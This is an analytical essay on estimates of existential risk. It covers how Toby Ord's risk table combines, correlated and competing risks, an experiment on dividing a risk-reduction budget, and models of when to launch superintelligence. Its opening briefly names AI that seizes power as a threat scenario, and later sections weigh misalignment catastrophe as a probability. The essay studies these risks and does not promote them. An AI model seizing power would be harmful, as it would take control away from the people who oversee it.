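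What the AI entry covers is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) lists several possibilities, including AI that seizes power, AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, and AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Ord mostly discusses AI seizing power, but he also mentions deliberate misuse, and the table has no other AI entry. If the 10 percent includes misuse, it is too broad to compare with Beckstead's figure. Otherwise, some of the risk from AI must be in other entries or missing from the table.

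### From the entries to one in six

The entries in the table add up to 19 percent, which is closer to 1 in 5 than to Ord's total of 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each one, 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 and so on. The result is 82.2 percent, which leaves a total risk of 17.8 percent, or about 1 in 5.6. Rounding may account for the difference between this and Ord's figure.

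Adding the risks overstates the total because it counts twice any future in which two catastrophes would occur. Suppose that, out of 300 futures, AI would cause a catastrophe in 30 and an engineered pandemic would cause one in 10. If the two are independent, they coincide in 1 future, so the number lost is 39, or 13 percent. If they never coincide, it is 40. If the pandemic would strike only in futures where AI would too, it is 30. Compared with independence, positive correlation therefore lowers the total and negative correlation raises it. The total for the whole table could range from 10 percent, if every other danger struck only in futures that AI would also ruin, to 19 percent, if no two dangers coincided.

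A world that is bad at cooperating probably handles both pandemics and AI badly, which would make the correlation between the two risks positive. War between great powers has a similar effect. Ord thinks such wars account for more than one percentage point of existential risk this century, but he gives nuclear war only a tenth of a point. Most of that risk must therefore come through other entries in his table, and adding war as a separate entry would count it twice. The correlation could also be negative if fast AI progress brought better vaccines but raised the risk of losing control of AI.

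The reasoning so far treats each entry as the chance that a danger would strike if nothing else had struck first. The entries could instead mean the chance that each danger is the one that ruins humanity's prospects. That can happen only once, so the entries would not overlap, and their sum of 19 percent would be the correct total however the dangers were correlated. The AI entry fits this meaning better, because Ord multiplied his 50 percent by his 20 percent without supposing that other dangers had been removed.

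The choice matters much less than the uncertainty in the entries. Ord warned that each could easily be three times higher or lower, and Aird thought even that sounded surprisingly precise for such a topic. If the risks are independent, making the AI entry alone three times lower or higher changes the total from 17.8 percent to 12 or 36 percent.

The table also shows how little early catastrophes would change an estimate like Ord's. The risks other than AI add up to about 9 percent over the century. Even if all of that risk came before advanced AI, his 10 percent estimate for AI would rise only to about 11 percent (10 ÷ 0.91) when conditioned on surviving until then. Someone who accepts these numbers can't cite earlier dangers as a reason to lower a misalignment estimate from 15 percent to 5 percent.

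### What Ord has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

The estimated risk from climate change fell for two reasons. Countries had put themselves on a path to lower emissions than the worst forecasts assumed, and scientists had narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord pointed out that people had reduced the risk by acting on emissions, whereas the narrower range showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along. Only the progress on emissions is a reason to expect people to handle the next threat better.

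Ord thought some changes had lowered the risk from AI and others had raised it. Language models were not by nature agents that pursue goals, so the scenario he had emphasised in the book no longer applied directly, and governments had started to take the danger seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing one another. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that newer training methods had made the models more like agents again, which he found "quite sad", and that the case for existential risk from AI was "certainly less speculative now". The Generalist, introducing another interview with him, still gave his overall estimate as roughly one in six.

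In 2020, Ord gave a 50 percent chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it arrived, which made the unconditional risk 10 percent. He later told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By this he meant systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. That is at least as dramatic as what he forecast in 2020, so his estimate for the whole century must now be above 50 percent. If it were 90 percent and he still gave a 20 percent chance of disaster afterwards, the unconditional risk would be 18 percent. To keep the unconditional risk at 10 percent, he would have to lower the conditional risk to about 11 percent. At least one of his three original numbers must have changed, even if his total for all existential risks is still about one in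 six.

AI also accounts for a large share of the total risk in other forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), by a columnist, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population by 2050 at under 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent. AI's share of the risk would be less than three fifths, compared with exactly three fifths in Ord's table. But the deaths of a tenth of the population would be much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the percentages themselves are not comparable with Ord's.

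### A serious response is already in the figure

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that his estimates include the possibility that "we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. If he had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying at their current levels, his total would have been about twice as high, or 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. He didn't assume this because he wanted to estimate the chance that a catastrophe will actually happen. Anyone who quotes 1 in 6 as the risk under business as usual is therefore giving about half of Ord's figure for that case. If a serious response would remove the risk completely, the two totals imply even odds that humanity responds seriously. If some risk would remain after a serious response, the odds of one must be better than even.

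Rohin Shah estimated the risk from misalignment at about 10 percent if longtermists take no action and about 5 percent unconditionally. He described the 5 percent figure as even more made up than the 10 percent one, and said all his other figures were heavily anchored on the 10. He later raised the unconditional estimate to about 9 percent and added about 5 points to the conditional one, which makes it roughly 15 percent.

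Ord's 10 percent should be compared with Shah's original unconditional estimate of 5 percent, not his conditional estimate of 10 percent. Ord's figure allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk, while Shah's conditional figure leaves out efforts by longtermists. Ord's estimate was therefore twice Shah's. Shah later revised his unconditional estimate to 9 percent, close to Ord's 10. Shah's condition also differs from business as usual because it removes only longtermists' work. He expected many other people to argue for caution when developers build powerful AI.

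Confusing the two estimates can also distort funding decisions. Suppose a grantmaker reads that the risk is 5 percent, assumes this is the risk without safety work, and expects such work to halve it. The result, 2.5 percent, counts the work twice. Another grantmaker might decide that 5 percent is low enough and stop funding the work. If other longtermists did the same, the risk would rise back towards 10 percent, because the 5 percent estimate assumes they continue the work.

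Shah expected all the longtermists' work to reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, which is the gap between the two figures. A donor deciding whether to give more needs an estimate of what additional work would achieve, which neither figure provides. When someone asked about a surprisingly large effort, Shah guessed the risk would be 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, a further reduction of only 1 to 1.7 points, because he expected diminishing returns. He thought very successful action might bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000.

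Newspapers usually report a single estimate without saying what it assumes. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. The article doesn't explain whether he assumes that companies carry on as they are or allows for new rules and better safety work. The summary at the top also changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends in three or four years. Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than Ord's 10 percent because it covers a tenth of the time and only extinction.

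### What removing one risk is worth

To survive, humanity has to get through every danger. If the dangers are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of the chances of surviving each, and:

gain from removing one danger = chance of that danger × chance of surviving all the others

In Ord's table, the chance of surviving everything except AI is 91.3 percent. Removing the 10 percent risk from AI would therefore raise the chance of survival by 9.1 percentage points. Removing engineered pandemics would raise it by 2.8 points, not 3.3, because some of the futures saved would be lost to AI or something else. The gains from removing each risk separately add up to 16.7 points, although the total risk is 17.8 percent. The other 1.1 points are futures in which at least two of the catastrophes would happen, so removing only one would not save them.

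These discounts are small because Ord thinks humanity will probably survive. They can be much larger for someone who thinks it probably won't, as an example from an online discussion shows. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a biological catastrophe in 2030 and, if humanity survives that, a 99 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2040. The chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99 percent. Removing the biological risk raises this to 1 percent, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. If there were no AI risk, removing the biological risk would raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, a gain 100 times as large.

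The biological project would lower the total risk from 99.01 to 99 percent. One participant in that discussion thought it should lower the total from 100 percent, the figure you get by adding the two risks, 1 and 99 percent. But that sum counts 0.99 percentage points twice, because in 99 percent of the cases where the biological risk would cause a catastrophe, AI would cause one anyway.

In this example, progress on alignment makes work on pandemics more valuable. If researchers cut the AI risk from 99 to 10 percent, removing the 1 percent biological risk becomes worth 0.9 points, ninety times as much as before. A person who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity has little reason to work on pandemics for the sake of the long-term future, but would have one as soon as the outlook for AI improved. (There are other reasons. In one future in a hundred, preventing the biological catastrophe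 gives everyone at least another ten years, which matters to the people alive and might help with alignment. The formula ignores this, though a model that gives each danger a date could include it.)

The value of removing a risk also depends on how it correlates with other risks. In the 300 futures described earlier, AI would ruin 30 and a pandemic 10. If only 1 future faces both, removing the pandemic saves 9 futures and removing AI saves 29. If all 10 pandemic futures are among the 30 that AI would ruin, removing the pandemic saves none and removing AI saves 20. However, a government that removed the pandemic risk by learning to cooperate with other governments might also lower the AI risk, and the formula would then understate the benefit.

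### When every risk is small

Few projects remove a danger completely, so the value of a small reduction is usually what matters. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 percent to 9 is better than raising the 40 percent to 80, even though the second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points. The first raises the chance of surviving both catastrophes from 1.6 percent to 3.6 percent, while the second raises it to 3.2 percent. The same absolute gain is worth more on the danger humanity is less likely to survive, because it is multiplied by the higher chance of surviving the other.

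When Elga described this work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco, objected that real risks are nothing like those in the study. One of its examples used disasters with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all three. If every risk is at most 10 percent, the chance of surviving the others is close to 1, and multiplying by it changes little. One can then add up the reductions in each risk and spend the money wherever it buys the largest reduction.

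Elga agreed that the effect was modest at that level, and noted Ord's similar observation in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that it hardly matters when all the risks are close to zero. Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the chance of surviving the first is worth 10 percent more than the same increase for the second. If the chance of surviving the first were 80 percent, the increase would be worth about 24 percent more.

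By the same calculation, Ord's figures (a 90 percent chance of surviving AI and 96.7 percent for engineered pandemics) make cutting AI risk by one percentage point worth 7 percent more than cutting pandemic risk by one point. A difference in cost would easily outweigh that. If a million dollars reduced pandemic risk by twice as many points as AI risk, the money should go to pandemics. For the pessimist in Cappelen and colleagues' table, who gives AI a 66 percent chance of destroying humanity, a one-point cut in AI risk is worth 2.8 times as much as the same cut in pandemic risk. At 95 percent, it is worth 19 times as much. Vasco's reply is convincing for anyone with estimates like Ord's, but it won't persuade people who consider doom likely, who are among those most eager to direct money to AI.

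### Dividing $100 million

Elga and colleagues tested whether people make such choices well when given the numbers. They asked each participant to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how much it would fall if the whole budget went to preventing that disaster. Spending half the budget on one disaster would achieve half the reduction. The participants' goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened.

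The best division depends on each disaster's ratio of the chance of surviving it to the amount the full budget would add to that chance. The researchers call this ratio "complacency", and money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. In an example with invented numbers, humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving disaster A, 40 percent for B and 60 percent for C. The full budget would add 40 percentage points to A, 40 to B or 30 to C, so the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 2.

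Spending on A improves the odds of surviving it, which raises its ratio. Once A has received half the budget, its ratio reaches 1, the same as B's, and the remaining half should be split equally between A and B. Both ratios end at 1.25, which is still below C's, so C gets nothing.

| How the money is divided | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 20% | 40% | 60% | 4.8% |
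| Everything on B | 20% | 80% | 60% | 9.6% |
| A third on each | 33% | 53% | 70% | 12.4% |
| Everything on A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 14.4% |
| Three quarters on A, a quarter on B | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |

The full budget adds 40 points whether it goes to A or B, but spending it on A is much better because A is the disaster humanity is least likely to survive.

The first experiment, in November 2023, used 120 sets of numbers, and each participant worked through six of them. The researchers recruited 1,199 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check.

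Participants divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when everything goes to one project and about 1.10 when each gets a third. The best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of the evenness may come from averaging different people's answers. If half the participants gave everything to A and the other half gave everything to B, their average would be an even split between the two, which nobody had chosen. The statistical test compares the 120 tasks rather than individuals, which suggests that the researchers averaged the participants' answers first.

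The other main finding is that participants responded fairly well to how much a project could achieve, but much less to how likely the disaster was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model, with one weight for each consideration, to both the best divisions and the participants' answers. The weight on what the money could achieve was 2.98 for the best divisions and 2.39 for participants. The weight on the chance of survival was 3.63 and 0.97, respectively. Averaging could shrink both weights, but there is no obvious reason why it would shrink one so much more than the other.

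Maximising the sum of the three survival chances would mean giving everything to the project with the largest effect. That rule also predicted participants' answers poorly, so they were not simply ignoring the fact that the chances multiply. The simple model fitted their answers better than either rule. People seem to treat the likelihood of a disaster and the power of the remedy as separate considerations, and to give the first too little weight.

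### Changing the wording

The participants may have understood the problem and only been bad at the arithmetic. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same 120 tasks to new participants in two versions. The first described each project by how much it raised the chance of avoiding a disaster, instead of how much it lowered the chance of the disaster. The second also gave the factor by which spending the full budget on a project would multiply the chance of avoiding its disaster. In the example above, that factor is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so participants could see which project should come first without calculating.

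Neither version helped. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other version and in the first experiment. That left 492 participants in the group that saw the extra number and 797 in the other group. Across both experiments, 2,072 participants remained.

Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording had little effect. But one of the tests they cite couldn't have found an effect, because it compares the average share of the budget that a project received under each wording. Every participant's three shares add up to 100 percent, so that average is always one third. A regression suited to shares of a total is better evidence, and it also found no significant difference. Other results, though, suggest that the new wordings made participants' answers slightly worse. The correlation between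 their answers and the best divisions fell from 0.74 to 0.52 under both new wordings, and the weight on the chance of survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 under one and 0.40 under the other.

The researchers suggest letting decision-makers choose between complete budgets, each labelled with the overall risk remaining. In the example, they would see that an even split gives a 12.4 percent chance of survival and the best division gives 15 percent, without having to compare the projects. This seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test it, and whoever writes the labels still has to calculate the risk correctly.

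Governments and foundations may not make the same mistake. The participants were members of the public who divided an imaginary budget among abstract disasters in a task that took about 15 minutes. Elga and colleagues want to repeat the study with policymakers. They also acknowledge that real projects usually have diminishing returns, so the first million dollars achieves more than the last. That is a good reason to spread money around, and people who learned to do so elsewhere may have carried the habit into a task where it didn't apply.

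The survival chances in the tasks could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, but with odds like Ord's the same mistake would reduce the chance of survival very little. Suppose a budget could take a total of two percentage points off AI risk and the risk from engineered pandemics, starting from Ord's 10 and 3.3 percent. Spending it all on AI is best and raises the chance of surviving both by 1.93 points, compared with 1.88 for an even split.

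## Models of AI arriving before or after other dangers

The three disasters in Elga and colleagues' experiment had no dates, whereas real dangers overlap for decades. Statisticians call these competing risks and have studied them since 1760, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox.

### Smallpox and the other causes of death

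Bernoulli started from Edmund Halley's table of how many people in Breslau survived to each age. The table did not give causes of death, so he assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who haven't had it and kills one in eight of those it infects. In *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, which Sally Blower republished with a commentary in 2004, he applied these rates to 1,300 newborn children.

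By age 24, smallpox has killed about 98 of them and 572 are still alive. Without smallpox, 652 would be alive, only 80 more, because the other 18 would have died of something else by then. Removing smallpox raises the average length of life from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

The chance of dying of a cause can therefore mean either the crude probability, which is the chance when all the other causes are present, or the net probability, which is the chance if that cause were the only one. The net probability is usually higher. In the first section's example, the forecaster's 12 percent was a crude probability of a misalignment catastrophe, and her 15 percent was the net probability if the two dangers were unrelated.

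*Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) explains that the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert soon found a method that works for any cause of death. He divided the number of people who die of the cause at each age by the number still alive at that age. This gives the cause's hazard, the rate at which it kills those still alive. To calculate survival without the cause, one sets its hazard to zero and uses only the remaining hazards.

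The same method works for catastrophes. Let a be the yearly hazard from AI, λ (the Greek letter lambda) the yearly hazard from everything else, and T the number of years. If both hazards stay constant and the dangers are independent:

overall risk = 1 − e^(−(a + λ)T)

risk from AI, with the other dangers present = a ÷ (a + λ) × overall risk

risk from AI, without the other dangers = 1 − e^(−aT)

If the yearly hazard is 0.2 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from everything else, then over 75 years AI ends 13.4 percent of futures and the other dangers end 6.7 percent, for an overall risk of 20.1 percent. Without the other dangers, AI would end 13.9 percent of futures, which would also be the overall risk. If both hazards were ten times as high, removing the other dangers would raise the figure for AI from 60 to 78 percent.

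### What a record of deaths can't show

Suppose a researcher keeps 100 animals. Disease A kills 20 of them young, and disease B kills 40 of the remaining 80 in old age. If a vaccine had prevented disease A, how many would have died of B? If the diseases are independent, B would have killed half of the 20 saved animals too, for a total of 50. If A killed only frail animals that B would have killed later, the total would be 60. If every animal that A killed was resistant to B, the total would stay at 40. The researcher's record of deaths is the same in all three cases.

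Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. For any record of times and causes of death, there is a set of independent risks that would have produced it. So if a researcher assumes independence and the calculations match the data, the match is no evidence that the assumption is true. The error can be large. With one set of values in Tsiatis's example, 37 percent of animals would reach age 10 if the first cause of death were the only one, but a researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14 percent, even from a perfect record.

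In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré established conditions under which explanatory variables, such as a person's age or habits, overcome the problem. But their method needs many cases that differ from one another, and humanity is a single case.

Forecasters of existential catastrophe don't have even the kind of record that Tsiatis showed to be insufficient, so no data support the assumption of independence behind the 13.9 percent above. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 13.4 percent, if AI would not have caused a catastrophe in any of the futures that the other dangers ended, to 20.1 percent, if it would have caused one in all of them within the 75 years. Removing the other dangers therefore lowers overall risk by between 0 and 6.7 points.

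Narrowing that range requires an argument about causes. Tsiatis reached much the same conclusion about medicine, and quoted another statistician who asked whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. If poor cooperation makes both pandemics and AI more dangerous, as seemed likely for the risks in Ord's table, the true figure is above 13.9 percent.

### A danger that removes other dangers

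In these examples, surviving AI does nothing to reduce the other dangers. Surviving inoculation against smallpox, which was controversial in Bernoulli's time, did reduce a later danger. A doctor deliberately gave the patient a mild infection. This carried a small immediate risk of death, but patients who survived were protected for life from a disease they would otherwise have risked catching every year.

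Bernoulli calculated how dangerous inoculation could be before it did more harm than good. Inoculating every newborn would leave the average length of life unchanged if it killed 1 in 9.43, or 10.6 percent. Smallpox killed only about one person in thirteen, so inoculation at that risk would kill more people than the disease. It would still break even in years of life because most smallpox victims had already survived infancy, when death from other causes was most common. A two-year-old could expect to live another 38 years, compared with fewer than 27 for a newborn. The acceptable risk therefore depends on whether one counts deaths or years, and a similar choice matters a great deal for AI.

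In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI much more capable than people would virtually eliminate the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, if humanity survived its arrival. It would also reduce many human-caused risks. Bostrom distinguishes between state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which come with a single transition. Superintelligence might remove dangers of both kinds.

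The order in which technologies arrive can change the overall risk. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk, and other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, carry 8 percent between them. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other risks, overall risk is 10 percent. If it comes last, overall risk is 8 + 0.92 × 10, or 17.2 percent.

But superintelligence that comes later may be safer, because researchers have had longer to work on it. If the extra time reduced its risk from 10 percent to less than 2.2 percent, it would be better for superintelligence to come last. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development offers a way to avoid this dilemma. If governments and funders slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, superintelligence can come before synthetic biology without coming any sooner than it otherwise would.

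Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter. This is the idea that something must usually stop life from spreading through space, since we see no sign of aliens. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks. The argument is weaker if the obstacle is behind us, for example because life rarely begins.

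### When delay helps

Whether to wait depends on how fast AI is becoming safer and how dangerous everything else is. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence after t years. It plays the part of m in the first section, except that it changes with the date. Assume that surviving the launch removes all other dangers for good. Humanity's chance of coming through is then the chance of surviving the other dangers until the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch itself:

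chance of coming through = e^(−λt) × (1 − p)

A short delay helps if this is rising with t. Its rate of change is e^(−λt) multiplied by the difference between the yearly fall in p and λ(1 − p). Delay therefore helps as long as:

yearly fall in p > λ(1 − p)

Suppose the yearly risk from other dangers, λ, is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI, p, is 10 percent. Out of 100,000 futures, a year's delay loses 100 to other dangers. AI would have ended 10 of those anyway, so the net loss is 90 futures, or 0.09 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if another year of safety research lowers the AI risk by more than that, say from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

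The factor 1 − p assumes that the risk from other dangers during the delay is independent of the risk from AI. If every future lost during the delay would have been lost to AI anyway, waiting would not lower the overall chance of survival. If none of them would have been, the threshold would be the full 0.1 points.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, gives a version of this rule in which AI risk falls by a constant fraction each year. If that fraction is 10 percent and λ, the yearly risk from other dangers, is 0.1 percent, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 10 percent, that takes about 23 years. Overall risk is then 3.3 percent, compared with 10 percent from launching at once. Other dangers during the wait account for 2.3 points of the 3.3.

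Binder points out that if the other dangers never fall below some fixed level, the rule always favours launching at some point, no matter how dangerous AI is. If AI risk stays at 90 percent, for example, launching gives humanity a 10 percent chance of lasting indefinitely, whereas a constant yearly risk from other dangers is certain to end it eventually. But at 0.1 percent a year, that would take 1,000 years on average. The model gives those years no value in themselves, and leaves out the possibility that people might use them to reduce the other dangers without superintelligence.

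Governments may also use a higher λ than humanity as a whole should, because they care most about their own survival. A government threatened by nuclear war that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent would be willing to launch at an AI risk of about 9 percent. Binder warns that publishing a new safety technique could backfire if it lowered the AI risk enough for such a government to launch, but not enough for humanity to want it to. This would raise overall risk only if the government would otherwise have waited until somebody more patient launched a safer system.

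### Two models with opposite answers

Open Philanthropy tried an early version of this calculation in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*. It took its inputs from the 2008 conference survey in Aird's spreadsheet. The survey's median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to about 0.16 points a year.

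If advanced AI arrived a year earlier and turned out safe, humanity would avoid a year of those other risks. AI risk would have to rise by 3.3 percent of its original value, from 5 to about 5.16 percent, to cancel this benefit. If AI arrived five years earlier, the risk would have to rise by 16.5 percent of its original value.

The post does not estimate how much AI risk would rise, because its author couldn't find a simple and reasonable way to model that. It gives only an example, in which 20 more years of research would halve AI risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, so each year would lower it by 0.125 percentage points. That is less than 0.16, so faster AI progress would reduce the risk of extinction. If the same research took only 15 years, each year would lower AI risk by 0.167 points, and slower progress would be better. Open Philanthropy concluded that the overall effect was unclear.

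The survey's 5 percent is also an unconditional figure, but the delay rule uses the risk given that superintelligence arrives. If respondents thought there was a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2100, the conditional risk was 10 percent. Halving that over 20 years would lower the risk by an average of 0.25 percentage points a year, enough to favor delay. Converting the unconditional figure therefore reverses the example's conclusion, even though the respondents' beliefs about AI are the same.

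McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, started from a much higher AI risk, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022. This was a guess between 90 percent, his figure for a world where nobody had worked on alignment, and Ord's 10 percent, which already takes into account a serious effort to solve it. He also guessed that solving alignment would take about 50 years, so each year of research would lower the risk by 1 percentage point.

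McAleese first compared that with state risks alone. Using Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, he put their total at 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay therefore seemed to reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it added in state risk. If AI would have destroyed half of the futures lost to state risks anyway, as his own 50 percent estimate of AI risk implies, the ratio is about 600. Even if he had overestimated the rate of progress a hundredfold, delay would still reduce risk more than it added.

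He was much less certain when he considered step risks. He calculated from Ord's table that engineered pandemics and other new technologies carried about an 8 percent risk over the century, close to the 10 percent for AI. He concluded that speeding up AI might reduce overall risk if these other risks were increasing or higher than the risk from AI, and that delaying AI would reduce it if they were low or falling.

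By his numbers, the case for delay is stronger than he suggests. Spread evenly over a century, an 8 percent risk is about 0.08 percent a year. With AI risk at 50 percent, delay is worthwhile if research lowers that risk by more than 0.04 points a year, far less than the 1 point he expected. Timing could change the answer. Suppose the whole 8 percent came from one technology due next year. Launching superintelligence just before it would give humanity a 50 percent chance of survival. Waiting one year would expose humanity to both dangers and lower that chance to 0.92 × 51, or 46.9 percent. But waiting five years would raise it to 0.92 × 55, or 50.6 percent, so a long enough delay would still improve the odds.

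Open Philanthropy's post also gives an opposite example, in which advanced AI is due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, since AI would have come first anyway. Assuming that risk is spread evenly over time obscures this, because every year of faster progress then appears to bring the same benefit.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

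In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary human mortality. He calculates what would be best for people already alive, so a death from old age counts against delay, just as a nuclear war does.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. A successful launch would lower that rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

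If people can wait for AI to become safer, the answer depends on how dangerous it is at the start. When AI risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, Bostrom's model gives these results:

- with a starting risk of 5 percent, launch at once
- with 20 percent, wait about 8 months
- with 50 percent, wait 9.4 years

These dates all follow from the rule of launching once the risk is no higher than about 19 percent. Binder's model has almost the same rate of safety progress but a threshold of 1 percent. The difference comes almost entirely from λ, which is 25 times as high in Bostrom's calculation because it includes ordinary deaths.

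The choice between the two thresholds depends on whose survival counts. Suppose AI risk has fallen to 19 percent, and other causes pose an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year. Waiting until AI risk is about 1 percent would take another 28 years and reduce overall existential risk to about 4 percent. But at a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, half the people now alive would die in the meantime. Launching early gives the average person alive today a longer life expectancy, even though waiting would make humanity much more likely to survive.

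In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but put that off for future work "which might never get done". The paper's percentages therefore can't be used as estimates of the existential risk humanity should accept.

Even under his assumptions, the results are sensitive to how people value the future. If AI risk is 50 percent and no safety progress is possible, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If each future year of life is also counted as worth 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. The best date also differs from person to person, because someone who is old or seriously ill gains more from an early launch than someone who is young and healthy.

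Bostrom also considers when to wait. Before superintelligence exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it is built, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, then slower gains. For many of his settings, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue safety work if it fails. This helps only if they are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

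Some readers took the paper as an argument for speed. Olle Häggström, discussing it in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version expected people to quote the paper's calculations in support of acceleration, even though the calculations leave out almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defended studying the interests of existing people as one part of a more complete view. That seems a fair defence of the paper, but it also implies that the surgery analogy alone can't justify a launch date.

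### Which assumptions decide the answer

The table applies the delay rule to each model's inputs. AI risk is the risk from launching at the start, and the threshold, λ(1 − p), is the minimum yearly fall in AI risk needed for delay to help.

| Inputs | Other risk per year | AI risk | Yearly fall in AI risk | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's example | 0.16% | 5% | 0.125 points | 0.16 points | Speed up |
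| The same, with an even chance that AI arrives | 0.16% | 10% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points | Delay |
| McAleese, state risks only | 0.003% | 50% | 1 point | 0.0015 points | Delay |
| McAleese, with step risks spread evenly | 0.09% | 50% | 1 point | 0.04 points | Delay |
| Binder, starting from 10 percent | 0.1% | 10% | 1 point | 0.09 points | Delay |
| Bostrom, starting from 5 percent | 2.5% | 5% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points | Launch at once |

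Apart from Bostrom's, the models that include new technologies have estimates of the other risks that differ by at most a factor of two. Their estimates of safety progress differ by a factor of eight, and nobody has measured that progress. Open Philanthropy's figure is an illustration, Binder's is an assumption, and McAleese's follows from a guess about how long alignment will take. Whether delay would help depends first on how much safer another year would make AI, which probably depends on what people do with the year. A pause in which safety researchers also lost access to the newest systems might produce very little progress on safety.

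All these models also assume that if humanity survives AI, the other dangers disappear. If AI removed only half of them, delay would add half as much risk, and the threshold would be half as high. If advanced AI made the other dangers worse, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce, the threshold would be below zero and delay would help even if AI never became safer. Open Philanthropy noted that nuclear weapons might stay dangerous after advanced AI arrived, while biological weapons might become much less dangerous.

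The other dangers may also change before the launch. Bostrom reviews a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth may raise near-term risk but shorten the dangerous period. He also expects that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, through new bioweapons, drone swarms or a war between great powers. This would raise λ at the point where he recommends a pause.

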